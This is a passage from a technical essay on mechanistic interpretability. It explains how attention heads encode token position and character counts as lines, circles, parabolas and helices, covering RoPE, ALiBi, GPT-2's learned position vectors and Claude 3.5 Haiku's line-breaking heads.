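The score is highest at j = i − c. With w = 30°, c = 1 and i = 10, the query is at 270°, or (0, −1). The keys for positions 8, 9 and 10 are at 240°, 270° and 300°, and their scores are 0.866, 1 and 0.866. Looking back one step means turning the vector for position 10 back by 30°, and the same turn works from every position. Anthropic researchers have reported that heads also rotate curves of character counts.

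If the position codes lie on a circle, the score is shift-invariant only for a particular kind of matrix. *Translational Equivariance in Kernelizable Attention* (2021) proves that the product of the query and key matrices, restricted to the plane of the circle, must be a rotation times a scale factor:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\alpha & \beta\\ -\beta & \alpha\end{pmatrix}, \qquad\text{with the score } \alpha\cos w(i-j)+\beta\sin w(i-j)$$

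For the example above, α = cos 30° = 0.866 and β = sin 30° = 0.5. A reflection instead gives cos(w(i + j)), which depends on the sum of the two positions. So a circular code doesn't guarantee a shift-invariant score. To get one, a model that learns its own weights must also learn the rotation.

A single circle also repeats its scores. At 30° per token, it does so every 12 tokens, so a query at position 20 gives the tokens at positions 19 and 7 the same score of 1. Adding a second circle with a period of 5 tokens breaks the tie, because position 19 now scores 2 and position 7 scores 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Together, the two circles repeat only every 60 tokens.

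Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, builds many such circles into each head. It divides the coordinates of every query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If R is the rotation for one step, the score is

$$\frac{(R^i q_i)\cdot(R^j k_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{q_i\cdot R^{\,j-i}k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

In the standard version, pair r turns by 10000^(−(r−1)/m) radians per token, where m is the number of pairs. A head with 128 coordinates has 64 pairs. The fastest completes a full turn in about 6 tokens and the slowest in about 54,000.

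In 2021, the research group EleutherAI published a derivation of Jianlin Su's RoPE from shift invariance, the requirement that dot products depend only on the difference between positions. The derivation represents each pair of coordinates as a length and an angle, then solves for a function of vector and position that meets this requirement. Comparing a query and a key at the same position shows that the function cannot change their lengths. Comparing neighbouring positions shows that the angle must increase by the same amount at every step. The derivation yields only rotation because it applies the same function to queries and keys. A line needs a different function for each, as in the factors (1, i) and (−j, 1).

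### A parabola: neither linear nor periodic

The parabola from the earlier table of layouts also lets a head look back c steps. With the key (j, j²) for position j and the query (2(i − c), −1) for position i, the score is

$$2(i-c)\,j - j^2 = (i-c)^2 - \big(j-(i-c)\big)^2$$

The score peaks at j = i − c. For i = 10 and c = 1, the score is 18j − j², which is 80 at j = 8, 81 at j = 9 and 80 at j = 10. Doubling the query would double the margin between the peak and its neighbors. Unlike the score from a circle, this parabola has no second peak further back.

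The claim that shift-invariant scores force position onto a line or a circle is false as stated, because a parabola satisfies the same premises. Position is still linearly decodable from the parabola, as it is from the line.

The drawback is that the second coordinate gets large, reaching 1,000,000 at position 1,000. The bfloat16 number format, common in language models, keeps about eight significant binary digits, so it would store the squares of 999 and 1,000 as the same number.

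Øhrstrøm, Cabral Muchacho and colleagues (2026), in *Parabolic Positional Encoding*, built the parabola into transformers for images, video and other visual data. They first pass the difference between two tokens' positions through a learned matrix. For each component Δ_ℓ of the result, they add a parabola to the score:

$$s_{ij} = q_i\cdot k_j + \sum_\ell \left(a_{i\ell}\,\Delta_\ell^2 + b_{i\ell}\,\Delta_\ell\right), \qquad a_{i\ell} < 0$$

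The attending token's content determines a and b, and therefore where each parabola peaks and how steeply it falls. For instance, the peak is at Δ = −1 when a = −1 and b = −2. Øhrstrøm and colleagues show that separate query and key vectors reproduce this score exactly, with 10 extra coordinates for images. They trained classifiers on images of 224 × 224 pixels and tested them at 1024 × 1024, about 21 times as many pixels. The parabolic model classified 74.9% correctly, compared with 64.4% for the next-best encoding and 42.3% for RoPE.

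### One formula for the built-in encodings

In December 2025, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Representational Position Encoding*, brought ALiBi and RoPE under one formula. Their framework, GRAPE, represents a move of n positions by the matrix

$$G(n) = \exp(n\omega L) = I + n\omega L + \frac{(n\omega L)^2}{2} + \dots$$

Here I is the identity matrix, L is a fixed matrix called the generator, and ω sets the step size. Applying G(m) and then G(n) is the same as applying G(n + m). GRAPE multiplies the query by G(i) and the key by the inverse transpose of G(j), so the score depends on the positions i and j only through their difference.

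If L generates a rotation, the series adds up to a rotation by an angle proportional to n. The inverse transpose of a rotation is the rotation itself, so queries and keys rotate in the same way. RoPE applies one such rotation to each pair of coordinates.

ALiBi comes from a generator L whose square is zero, so the series stops after two terms and G(n) = I + nωL changes linearly with n. Zhang and colleagues extend the query to (q, 1, 0) and the key to (k, 0, 1), and choose L so that it links the two constant coordinates. The score becomes q · k + β(j − i), which is ALiBi with slope β. A generator whose cube is zero but whose square is not would also keep the n² term and produce a parabola, but they don't use one.

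The table lists the simplest members of the family. The number of coordinates leaves out terms that the softmax ignores.

| Step from one key to the next | Path of the key | Terms in the score | Key coordinates | Keys and queries both bounded in unlimited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector | Line | i − j | 1 | No |
| Multiply by a positive μ other than 1 | Ray, with steps that grow or shrink | μ^(i−j) | 1 | No |
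| Rotate | Circle | cos w(i − j), sin w(i − j) | 2 | Yes |
| Add a vector that itself changes by a fixed amount | Parabola | i − j, (i − j)² | 2 | No |
| Rotate and add a fixed vector | Helix | Those of the line and the circle | 3 | No |

In language models of moderate size, the built-in line (ALiBi) works at least as well as the built-in circle (RoPE). Zhang and colleagues trained models on 50 billion tokens and averaged their scores over seven benchmarks. ALiBi scored 52.9 to RoPE's 51.7 at 353 million parameters, and 56.4 to RoPE's 55.8 at 770 million.

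ALiBi and RoPE both supply position inside the attention head, so a model that uses them doesn't need to store position in its residual stream. For these models, the theorem describes an encoding that engineers chose, not one that training will produce. The theorem does predict the result of training for models such as GPT-2, which adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream. GPT-2's learned vectors lie roughly on a helix.

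### Why a line serves only a finite range

The circle is the only path in the table on which both the keys and the matching queries can stay bounded indefinitely. On a ray with shrinking steps, for example, the keys stay bounded but the queries grow without limit. This matters because, as Lian notes, layer normalisation limits the length of the vectors that most attention layers read, however long the text is. The queries and keys computed from those vectors are therefore bounded too.

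If queries and keys must both stay bounded over unlimited positions, a term p(d) · μ^d can appear in the score only if p is constant and μ has absolute value 1. That leaves constants and sine waves. The condition excludes even a penalty of the form 0.9^(i−j), which always lies between 0 and 1 for earlier tokens. As a product of a query and a key, the penalty is 0.9^i · 0.9^(−j), and at j = 100 the key's factor is already about 38,000.

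A sum of sine waves need not repeat exactly, because the periods may have no common multiple. But if the scores are bounded and the computer rounds them to a fixed number of digits, only finitely many runs of r consecutive scores are possible, so some run must occur twice. The recurrence continues both runs in the same way, so the scores repeat from there on. Huang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for transformers of bounded rank and precision, with a limit on the period that depends on the rank.

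A line still works over a finite range, but more positions require a larger query weight. Suppose layer normalisation confines a key coordinate to values between −10 and 10. If 2,000 positions are evenly spaced over this interval, neighbours differ by 0.01, and a penalty of 0.5 per token requires a query weight of 50. With 20,000 positions, the weight has to be 500. ALiBi avoids the need for such large weights by adding its penalty after the dot product.

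Lian proves that if every score lies between −B and B, no token in a text of t tokens can receive more than e^(2B)/t of the attention. For B = 3 and a million tokens, the limit is 0.04% per token, so the latest hundred tokens together get at most 4%. Circles produce bounded scores, so a head that relies on them alone can't keep its attention local as the text grows without limit.

Lian's experiments show this effect at practical lengths, using models with 25 million parameters trained on passages of 512 tokens. On texts 16 times as long, models using encodings with bounded scores, including RoPE, placed 63% to 90% of their attention on tokens more than 512 positions back. Models using encodings whose penalty always grows at least linearly with distance, such as ALiBi, placed only 1% to 2% there. Lian then added a linear penalty to trained RoPE models, only for distances beyond the training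 length. Their prediction error on the longest texts fell by an average of 2.25 nats per token. A drop of one nat means that the model gives the correct token e ≈ 2.7 times the probability.

Over short distances, a line and a circle are hard to tell apart because a small arc of a circle is nearly straight. In a 128-coordinate head, RoPE's slowest pair turns by only 6.6° over 1,000 tokens. Within that range, its sine term is almost proportional to distance, and its cosine term is almost a parabola. An experiment on texts of limited length may therefore not show which of these functions a head has learned.

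### Where the theorem loosens

**Finite context.** With n positions, n coordinates are enough for any function f, so the theorem restricts the layout only if the head uses far fewer coordinates than there are positions. Huang and colleagues' theory lets the model's width grow with the length of the text, so direct products of position vectors can be local, meaning zero beyond some fixed distance. An exponential polynomial cannot be local unless it is zero everywhere. In the same theory, products that also pass through a value matrix must be periodic, because the theory penalises the rank of those matrices.

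Language models usually use causal masking, which prevents tokens from attending to later ones, so f matters only for distances of zero or more. Over unlimited text, f must still be an exponential polynomial on those distances, but more preferences now have that form. For example, a table of the distances |i − j| among n positions has rank n without a mask, but with a mask |i − j| equals i − j, and one key coordinate is enough.

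*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) classes ALiBi, RoPE and T5's learned distance biases as shift-invariant, and learned position vectors as not shift-invariant. The mask also provides information about position, and models without any position encoding use it to recover the order of tokens. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the i tokens so far gives the first token a weight of 1/i. If the value path copies a marker from that token, later layers receive a signal that falls off as 1/i, which is not an exponential polynomial.

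A head only has to produce roughly the right attention weights, and approximating the scores can greatly lower the rank of the score matrix. Swin Transformer, an image model, learns a separate bias for each relative position. Wu and colleagues found that in some of its layers, 32 components retain over 99% of the energy (the sum of squared entries) of a 576 × 576 bias matrix.

An approximately shift-invariant score does not imply an approximate curve either. The random 128-coordinate keys described earlier are good enough for selecting the previous token, but they do not lie on a line, circle or parabola. We could predict a smooth curve only if we also assumed that training favours fewer coordinates or smaller errors than random keys allow.

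Some useful scores are not on the list. Lian proves that no finite-dimensional encoding of this type can produce a penalty that grows with the logarithm of distance. A logarithm is unbounded but grows more slowly than distance, whereas an unbounded exponential polynomial must, at infinitely many distances, grow at least in proportion to distance. Yet when Lian added a learnable logarithmic penalty to a RoPE model with 99 million parameters, its error at twice the training length fell from 3.60 to 3.01 nats per token. A head could approximate such a penalty over a limited range by combining several terms, and the resulting layout would depend on the range.

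**Preferences for particular positions.** Many heads give a large share of their attention to the first token, however far away it is. Such a token is called an attention sink. *You Need Better Attention Priors* (2026) uses sine and cosine terms with learnable weights for preferences about relative position, and adds a separate bias u(j) that depends only on the attended position. The softmax doesn't cancel u(j), which can have any shape and takes up one key coordinate. The theorem applies to such a head only after u(j) is removed. The split is ambiguous for a recency preference, since mj is both a shift-invariant preference and a bias of the form u(j).

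The derivation applies to any quantity that a head compares by subtraction, such as position, a count or a date. For weekdays the differences wrap around, so f(d + 7) = f(d). The only possible waves are those that fit a whole number of times into seven days, and apart from the constant there are three of them. A head that used all three with equal strength would place the seven days at equal distances from one another, so the wrap-around alone does not force the days onto a single circle.

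Names, and categories such as animals and tools, have no difference i − j for the score to depend on. Suppose a head should give a score of 5 when two tokens belong to the same one of seven categories, and 0 otherwise. No row of this table is a linear combination of the others, so the seven keys have to be linearly independent. Adding a constant to all of a query's scores doesn't change the softmax, which reduces the number of coordinates the head needs to six. Here the table of scores determines the readable layout up to an invertible linear map, but that layout has a separate direction for each category rather than a line or a circle.

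## Do learned position codes have the predicted form?

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) is a good test of this theory because its design doesn't fix the form of the position code. GPT-2 small learned 1,024 position vectors of 768 coordinates each, and training could have made them all unrelated. The theory predicts that if the heads read position through only a few coordinates, and their scores depend only on distance, the part of the vectors they read will follow a line, a circle, a helix or another exponential polynomial.

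### The helix in GPT-2

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In GPT-2 small, the top three of these directions account for about 90% of the variance of the position vectors, and along them the vectors form a helix. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) notes that researchers described this shape in 2022 and 2023. Among nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford, the helix is clear in all but OpenAI's largest, GPT-2 XL, where it is only rough.

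The vectors for the first and last positions, 0 and 1,023, don't fit the pattern and lie far from the rest. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* that the last vector is undertrained, because GPT-2 never has to predict a 1,025th token.

The full code has more than three dimensions. Ning and colleagues averaged GPT-2's residual stream over 128 passages and the middle layers, and positions formed a clear pattern in every pair of the first six components. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2023) estimate about 11 dimensions per layer. The main components of the input vectors are close to sine waves of different frequencies. The prediction holds so far, because sums of sine waves are exponential polynomials.

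However, position vectors can form a helix without producing shift-invariant scores. Song and Zhong prove that if the dot products between position vectors change smoothly with both positions, the vectors are close to combinations of a few slow cosine waves. This holds even if the dot products don't depend on distance alone. The helix therefore shows that neighbouring positions have similar vectors, which is a weaker property than shift invariance.

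A more direct test is how each head's attention depends on position. In GPT-2 small's first layer, this effect can be separated from the effect of content. Based on position alone, three of the twelve heads attend mostly to the last few tokens, and their pattern stays almost the same relative to the attending token, wherever that token is. Seven heads have a weaker bias toward recent tokens, and two spread their attention almost evenly. Shift invariance is therefore a reasonable approximation for at least the three local heads.

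Song and Zhong also trained a small transformer on addition problems, and its position code was not smooth. The lowest ten frequencies accounted for about 50% of the structure in the dot products between position vectors, compared with over 99% in GPT-2. This model also used query-key scores, so they do not produce a smooth curve on their own. In an addition problem, a head has to match digits with the same place value, and the distance between them varies with the lengths of the numbers. A shift-invariant score would be of little use, so the theorem would not predict a smooth curve. Song and Zhong conclude instead that smoothness probably reflects the nature of language data.

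### Why the curve might coil

One explanation from the online discussion of the helix is that its equal steps would let a head look back N tokens from any position with one fixed linear map. Different heads could use different N. This would help with common phrases, whose words keep their relative positions wherever the phrase occurs. But a line also has equal steps, so this doesn't explain why the code bends.

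Another suggestion was that the code coils because it has limited room. Suppose every coordinate has to stay between −1 and 1. Layer normalisation could impose such a limit. On a straight line along one coordinate, 1,024 evenly spaced positions are 0.002 apart. If they go twice round a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 0.012 apart, about six times as far. Positions 512 tokens apart then coincide, but a slow drift along a third direction separates them and turns the circle into a helix. Both explanations for the shape are conjectures.

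### What the first layer reads

Kamoda and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small's first layer uses the position vectors, from the weights alone. The input to this layer is a token vector plus a position vector p, which layer normalisation divides by a scale factor σ. The score then splits into six terms, two of which involve position but not the identity of the tokens, apart from the scale factors:

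$$\frac{b\cdot p_j}{\sigma_j}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{p_i^{T}\,W_Q^{T}W_K\,p_j}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

The vector b is fixed and comes from the constant GPT-2 adds to every query. The term with b depends only on the attended position and rises roughly linearly with it, except at the first and last few positions. GPT-2 has therefore learned something close to ALiBi's penalty, which engineers later built into other models. The other term depends on both the query's position and the attended position, and is shaped like a wave.

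Both terms favour nearby tokens, but when Kamoda and colleagues added them and applied the softmax, the wave almost disappeared and attention fell mainly on the most recent tokens. A single weighted sum of the position vector therefore produces most of the first layer's preference for recent tokens, and the curve contributes little.

They compared this with the model's attention from position 500 in real text. Head 7 behaved as the position terms predict. Head 1 mostly attended to its own position, because its scores for matching tokens, which range from about −50 to 100, outweigh its position scores, which range from −40 to 0.

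Other measurements of GPT-2's weights show that the first layer's query and key matrices align with the main position directions far more than they would by chance. The first MLP layer could also have read these directions but is largely insensitive to them. The position vectors lie mostly in directions that the token vectors hardly use, so a head can read one with little interference from the other.

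Song and Zhong found a similar alignment in a middle layer. After they set aside the diagonal of the score matrix, the largest remaining entries in many heads involved only about 20 position directions. This is good evidence that attention is the main part of the model that uses the position code, but it doesn't show whether the code adapted to the heads or the reverse.

### Blurring the position vectors

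If a head finds the previous token by rotating a position vector back by one step, it needs precise position vectors. One experiment removed this precision from GPT-2 small by averaging the vectors over groups of consecutive positions, so that all positions in a group shared one vector. The model's output hardly changed with groups of 5, 10 or 20, and began to break down only at around 50 or 100. In a prompt that required copying a word, the model still gave the correct word a probability of over 99%.

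The main previous-token heads (2.2, 3.3 and 4.11, written as layer.head and counted from zero) also kept almost the same attention patterns. The experimenter concluded that these heads get the exact order of nearby tokens from the causal mask. Because of the mask, early heads that spread their attention widely collect slightly different information at each position, which later heads can use. As a check, the experimenter restored the position vectors and stopped every fifth token from attending to the one before it in layers 0 to 3, which disrupted the pattern of head 4.11.

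To see what the early layers write, the experimenter ran prompts that repeat a single token 1,024 times and subtracted the average vector at each layer. The remainder again formed a helix. It lay in nearly the same three-dimensional subspace as the original, at angles of 8° to 10°, but followed a different curve. Averaging this later code in groups of ten severely damaged head 2.2. So head 2.2 relies on a position curve that the early layers have updated.

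Head 2.2's query points along the curve, at right angles to the direction of its own position, rather than at the token one step back. Suppose position lies on a circle that repeats every 512 tokens. A query that pointed at the desired token would give it a score of 1 and its neighbours 0.99992, so the head could barely tell them apart. With head 2.2's query, each token near the query's position scores about 0.012 more than the one before it, which is about 160 times the gap between 1 and 0.99992.

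With such a query, later tokens always score higher, but the causal mask hides all tokens after the current one. Head 2.2 also gives low scores to tokens that match the current token, including the current token itself, so the previous token scores highest. This also explains why previous-token heads have trouble when the same token occurs twice in a row.

On a circle, a query of this kind is the position vector turned by 90°, whatever the distance per step. Its score is sin(w(j − i)), which is still shift-invariant. Head 2.2 therefore still fits the theorem's description, but not the idea that it rotates back by one token. Positions on a straight line would also make later tokens score higher, so this behaviour doesn't explain the coil.

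Head 4.11 is much more precise, giving the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens combined. Averaging the position code just before this head had little effect on it. The experimenter attributes this to the head combining information about the previous token from six less precise heads in earlier layers. If so, the best previous-token head in GPT-2 small makes little direct use of the helix. The evidence comes mostly from attention plots for this one model, but it counts against treating the helix as a mechanism for attending to exact offsets.

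### Models with rotary encoding

RoPE supplies position inside each attention head, so if query-key scores cause GPT-2 to keep a position code in its residual stream, rotary models should have a weaker one. The evidence only partly supports this prediction.

Song and Zhong measured the position code by averaging the vectors at each position over many texts and subtracting the overall mean. The table gives their results on web text, averaged over layers. A relative size of 1 would mean the position code is as large as the vectors' total variation.

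| Model | How position enters | Relative size of position part | Estimated dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned vectors | 0.84 | 11.4 |
| BERT | Learned vectors | 0.78 | 12.5 |
| BLOOM | ALiBi | 0.30 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 | RoPE | 0.14 | 9.4 |

The position part is much smaller in the two models whose scores already include position. But the four models also differ in size and training data, so the position encoding may not be the only cause. The number of dimensions is about the same in all four.

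The average vector could also change with position simply because later tokens have more context. Ning and colleagues raise this possibility for LLaMA-7B, another rotary model. Its early positions form a long tail that runs into a dense cloud of later ones, with no helix. The researchers could not determine whether RoPE, the growing context or both produced the tail.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, tested whether attention in rotary models depends on absolute position. They first predicted attention from the distance between two tokens, with a separate parameter for each distance, and then added the tokens' positions. Across Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, the positions explained an additional 1% to 2% of the variance in the average head. The effect was 25% to 31% for the first five tokens, but about 3% for the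 12th to 25th.

Part of this effect comes from the causal mask, because the softmax for an early token divides attention among fewer tokens. When Ruscio and colleagues removed the mask, between 9% and 35% of the average effect remained, which they attribute to the residual stream. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, deleting the direction that best predicts position reduced the total effect by only 3%, while switching off 52 random heads reduced it by 17%. Heads in this model therefore don't get absolute position from a single direction in the residual stream.

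Even so, these models have some position information in their residual streams. Switching off the rotations at every layer made absolute position two to three times as visible in the attention. Ruscio and colleagues explain that the queries and keys contain position information that the rotations normally obscure.

Image models allow a cleaner comparison because they have no causal mask. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) compared four vision transformers that use learned position vectors with four that use RoPE.

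They analysed the learned codes with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. About 20 of its 3,840 features encoded position, and most of these responded to one or two adjacent rows or columns of patches. In one model, removing them cut a linear probe's accuracy at identifying a patch's exact position from 99.7% to 22.9%, while removing random features left it at 99.1%.

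Separate features for separate bands resemble a one-hot layout more than a line or circle. But a sparse autoencoder could also produce them by dividing a smooth curve into short stretches, so the result does not establish the code's shape.

The rotary models start with no position information in the residual stream, but the first few blocks of layers add some. At block 4, probes identified the row and column of patches at the image border with 95% to 100% accuracy. Accuracy for interior patches was 14% to 56%, compared with 7% for guessing. Rotations encode only the offset between patches, so absolute position has to come from a landmark, here the edge of the image.

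Mannes and colleagues also switched off the rotations in the first six blocks and restored them in the later ones. By the last block, the models had recovered 50% to 71% of the normal tendency for nearby patches to have similar vectors. Encoding position in the attention scores therefore doesn't keep it out of the residual stream.

It is less clear whether later heads need this rebuilt code. In each model, one head contributed most to the rebuilding, and switching off its rotations reduced classification accuracy more than switching off any other head's. But switching off the rotations also changes where that head attends, so the loss of accuracy may be unrelated to the code it writes.

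### Models without position encoding

The argument predicts strong pressure to build a position code in the residual stream of language models that get position information only from the causal mask. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, studied small models of this kind on tasks such as reversing a string of digits. For a given token, they measured how often the closer of two earlier tokens had the more similar vector. In untrained models, this share rose from about 50% at the input to between 97% and 99% after one attention layer.

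This happens because attention at neighbouring positions averages over almost the same set of earlier tokens. Suppose a head attends evenly to all tokens so far, and their vectors are orthogonal and equal in length. The averages over the first m and the first n tokens, with m smaller than n, then have a cosine similarity of √(m/n). For positions 10 and 20 this is 0.71, but for positions 100 and 110 it is 0.95. The similarity depends on the ratio of the positions, so this code lacks the shift-invariance the theorem requires.

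The averages also depend on which tokens the text contains, so an untrained model has no fixed direction for position. Zuo and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict a token's position, either from its vector or from that vector's similarity to the last token's vector. The similarity gave better predictions in almost all layers, both before and after the model was trained. So the order of tokens can be recovered from a model's vectors even when position doesn't lie on a fixed curve.

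Training turns this information into position preferences only slowly. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) compares a RoPE model with one that uses no position encoding, both trained on 16 billion tokens. The model without position encoding had a higher error throughout training. At the start, the gradients that would give its heads a position preference were far smaller than in the RoPE model, especially in deeper layers.

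Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, compared three language models, each with 665 million parameters and the same training settings. The first used RoPE and unrestricted attention in every layer. The second also used RoPE in every layer, but limited attention in half of them to a window of 128 tokens. The third had the same windows but used RoPE only in the windowed layers, so its long-range scores had no built-in position information.

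If this gap created pressure for a position code, the third model should have had the strongest one, but linear probes indicated that it represented the order of items in a list less well. Enouen and Galhotra also tested how the models recalled which box contained an object. The ratio of retrievals by place in the list to retrievals by content was 0.30 in the first model, 0.40 in the second and 0.14 in the third. This is only an indirect test, because an item's place in a list is not the same as its token position. But here, removing position from the long-range scores led the model to rely more on content, with no sign of a stronger position code.

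## Do other counted quantities follow the same pattern?

Engineers can build token position into the attention score, as with rotary encoding, but a model that needs the number of characters since the last line break has to learn a code for it. Character counts therefore test whether the theory extends beyond position. They form a smooth curve in most models researchers have examined, and in two of these, attention heads compare the count with a target by matching one curve to another. Some other ordered quantities, such as the size of a number, show no clear curve.

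### Line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To predict where a line will break, a model needs the number of characters in the line so far, the width of the document's lines and the length of the next word. The input doesn't include these numbers, because each token is represented by an arbitrary ID. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku makes this prediction.

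In one of their prompts, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the current line has reached 42 with the words "also called". The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should break the line. A shorter word such as "tin" would fit. For their measurements, the researchers replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability.

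They then averaged the layer-2 residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components explain 95% of the variance among these averages. The averages form something like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. A linear probe still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. The count is therefore linearly decodable even though it is not a one-directional feature, as with a value stored on a parabola.

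The vectors for nearby counts are similar. As the difference between two counts grows, the cosine between their vectors falls below zero and then rises above it again, a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. They also found ten features that each respond to a range of counts. The ranges widen towards the end of the line, so larger counts are represented less precisely.

### How heads compare the count with the line width

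The newline token at the end of a finished line stores that line's width on a second curve. Some attention heads, called boundary heads, attend from the current token back to this newline. To see how a boundary head compares the count with the width, the researchers trained a probe for every count and every width, then multiplied the count probes by the head's W_Q and the width probes by its W_K.

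Before this step, each count was most similar to the equal width, with a cosine of only about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues report that afterwards each count best matched a slightly larger width, with the highest cosine close to 1. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure. The boundary head therefore attends to the newline when the line is nearly full, whatever the line's width. Its score depends roughly on the difference between width and count, which is the condition under which the theorem restricts the layout.

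The offset is more informative than the cosine, because the angles between queries and keys can change while every score stays the same. A cosine near 1 therefore partly reflects how training happened to factor the score matrix into queries and keys.

Haiku has several boundary heads with different offsets, usually in sets of about three. One head is not enough because its output moves along nearly a straight line, going out as its attention to the newline rises and back as it falls. Two distances on opposite sides of the peak can therefore look the same. For example, one of Haiku's heads could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17 on its own.

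Suppose head A gives the newline 30%, 90% and 30% of its attention when 5, 11 and 17 characters remain, and head B gives it 80%, 40% and 10%. Head A's percentage is the same at 5 and 17, but the two heads' percentages form a different pair at each count, (30, 80), (90, 40) and (30, 10). In Haiku, the summed output of the boundary heads traces an evenly spaced curve, with 92% of the variance in two dimensions. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers predicted that there must be others, and found them.

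Several offsets also restrict the curve more than one does. A single head could work with curves of any shape, as long as the widths lay on a shifted copy of the counts' curve. A second head with another offset has to match the same two curves at a different shift. Linear maps can do both only if some linear map moves the points along the curve. That map is, at least approximately, the matrix S from the theorem, so the boundary heads together are better evidence for the theory than any one of them.

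### Evidence that the model uses the curve

When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the main directions of the count curve at one early layer, the model's error rose sharply where the next token was a newline and changed little elsewhere. In the aluminum prompt, they also replaced the average vector for the true count with the average for another count, at the last two tokens in three adjacent layers. Changing only the curve's six dimensions was enough to alter the model's decision about the line break. The same kinds of test gave similar results for the two-dimensional code for the remaining characters.

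They also found that the string "@@" can mislead the heads that count characters. In listings of code changes, this string marks a place where a new count might start. When they inserted it into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, it drew attention from heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one, and the model stopped predicting the break reliably. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The newline's probability was originally 0.79, and strings that drew more attention from these heads tended to lower it more.

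These experiments show that the model uses the information in the six dimensions and that attention helps produce it. They do not show that the bend is necessary, because each replacement moved the straight and curved parts of the code together. In the small model that finds the largest number in a sequence, Hindupur and colleagues replaced the two parts separately and found that they had different functions. A similar experiment on Haiku would give better evidence about whether the bend is necessary.

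### Two reasons for a curved code

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why the count takes up more than one dimension, and only one of them is about attention.

If a head reads the count i and the width k through one coordinate each, it can only scale, shift and multiply the two numbers. A count of 42 scores 2,100 with a width of 50 and 3,360 with a width of 80, so the head attends more when the line has more room left. No threshold on this score identifies a nearly full line at every width. If the count and width are represented as points on a circle, the score can peak at a fixed distance from the end of the line.

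This argument rules out a score with a single coordinate, but it doesn't rule out storing the count along a straight line. Suppose newline tokens carry a marker that other tokens lack. The head can use the query (i + 10, 1) and give newlines the key (1, −k) and every other token the key (0, 0). The newline's score is then i − k + 10. At a count of i = 42 and a width of k = 50, this is 2, and the newline gets 88% of the attention against one other token. A count of 72 and a width of 80 give the same result, while a count of 42 and a width of 80 give a score of −28 and almost no attention. The count and the width are each stored along a single direction here.

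Such a head detects that the end of the line of text is near, but it can't attend most strongly when exactly 11 characters remain, because its scores for counts represented along a straight line can peak only at an end. Haiku's boundary heads do peak at particular distances, which requires a curved representation. It is less clear that the task requires these peaks, since several heads with different thresholds could also measure how much room is left.

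The other reason is that a curve can keep neighbouring counts further apart than a straight line can, much like the suggestion that GPT-2's position code coils because it lacks room. If every vector must stay within a distance of 1 from the origin, 150 evenly spaced counts can have neighbours at most 0.013 apart on a straight line and 0.042 apart on a circle. Combining three smaller circles, which the vector goes around once, twice and three times over the same range, can increase the spacing to 0.09 while keeping the vector's length at 1.

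This second reason is about capacity, so it would apply equally if only an MLP or the unembedding read the count.

In Haiku's late layers, where the model determines whether the next word is longer than the space left, the code for the remaining characters curves only moderately. The two lengths lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat surface can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that less curvature is enough because the range is only about 15 characters. But the decision also needs only a threshold, which could also explain the lower curvature, so this case does not show which reason is right.

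### Rippled curves without attention

To isolate the effect of limited capacity, Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points, arranged in a circular order, on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side and repels all the others. The points settle into a rippled curve whose dot products oscillate like Haiku's, even though the simulation computes no queries or keys. In three dimensions, the curve looks like the seam of a baseball. It bends more when there are more dimensions or when the attraction reaches fewer neighbours.

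A calculation explains the ringing. Suppose we want 150 vectors arranged in a ring, each similar to its neighbours and orthogonal to the rest. This is easy in 150 dimensions, but the best approximation in five keeps only the strongest waves in the similarity pattern. A narrow peak built from so few waves overshoots on both sides, so the vectors for distant counts have negative similarity, and those for still more distant counts have positive similarity again.

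Packing therefore explains the bends and the ringing without attention. It doesn't fully explain the boundary heads, which need a linear map that slides the curve along itself. Gurnee and colleagues point out that packed curves in general, including the ones from their simulation, have no such map, whereas Haiku's curve does. This is the study's most useful result for the query-key account because it identifies a property that attention needs and that packing alone does not supply.

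Still, attention is not the only possible source of the property. The five-dimensional approximation also has a sliding map, because it consists of circles, and rotating each one by a suitable angle moves every point to the next. This structure arises whenever the similarity of two counts depends only on their difference. Haiku's curve is close to this form. Sine waves capture at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which capture the most variance possible. The sine waves leave out the gradual coarsening at larger counts.

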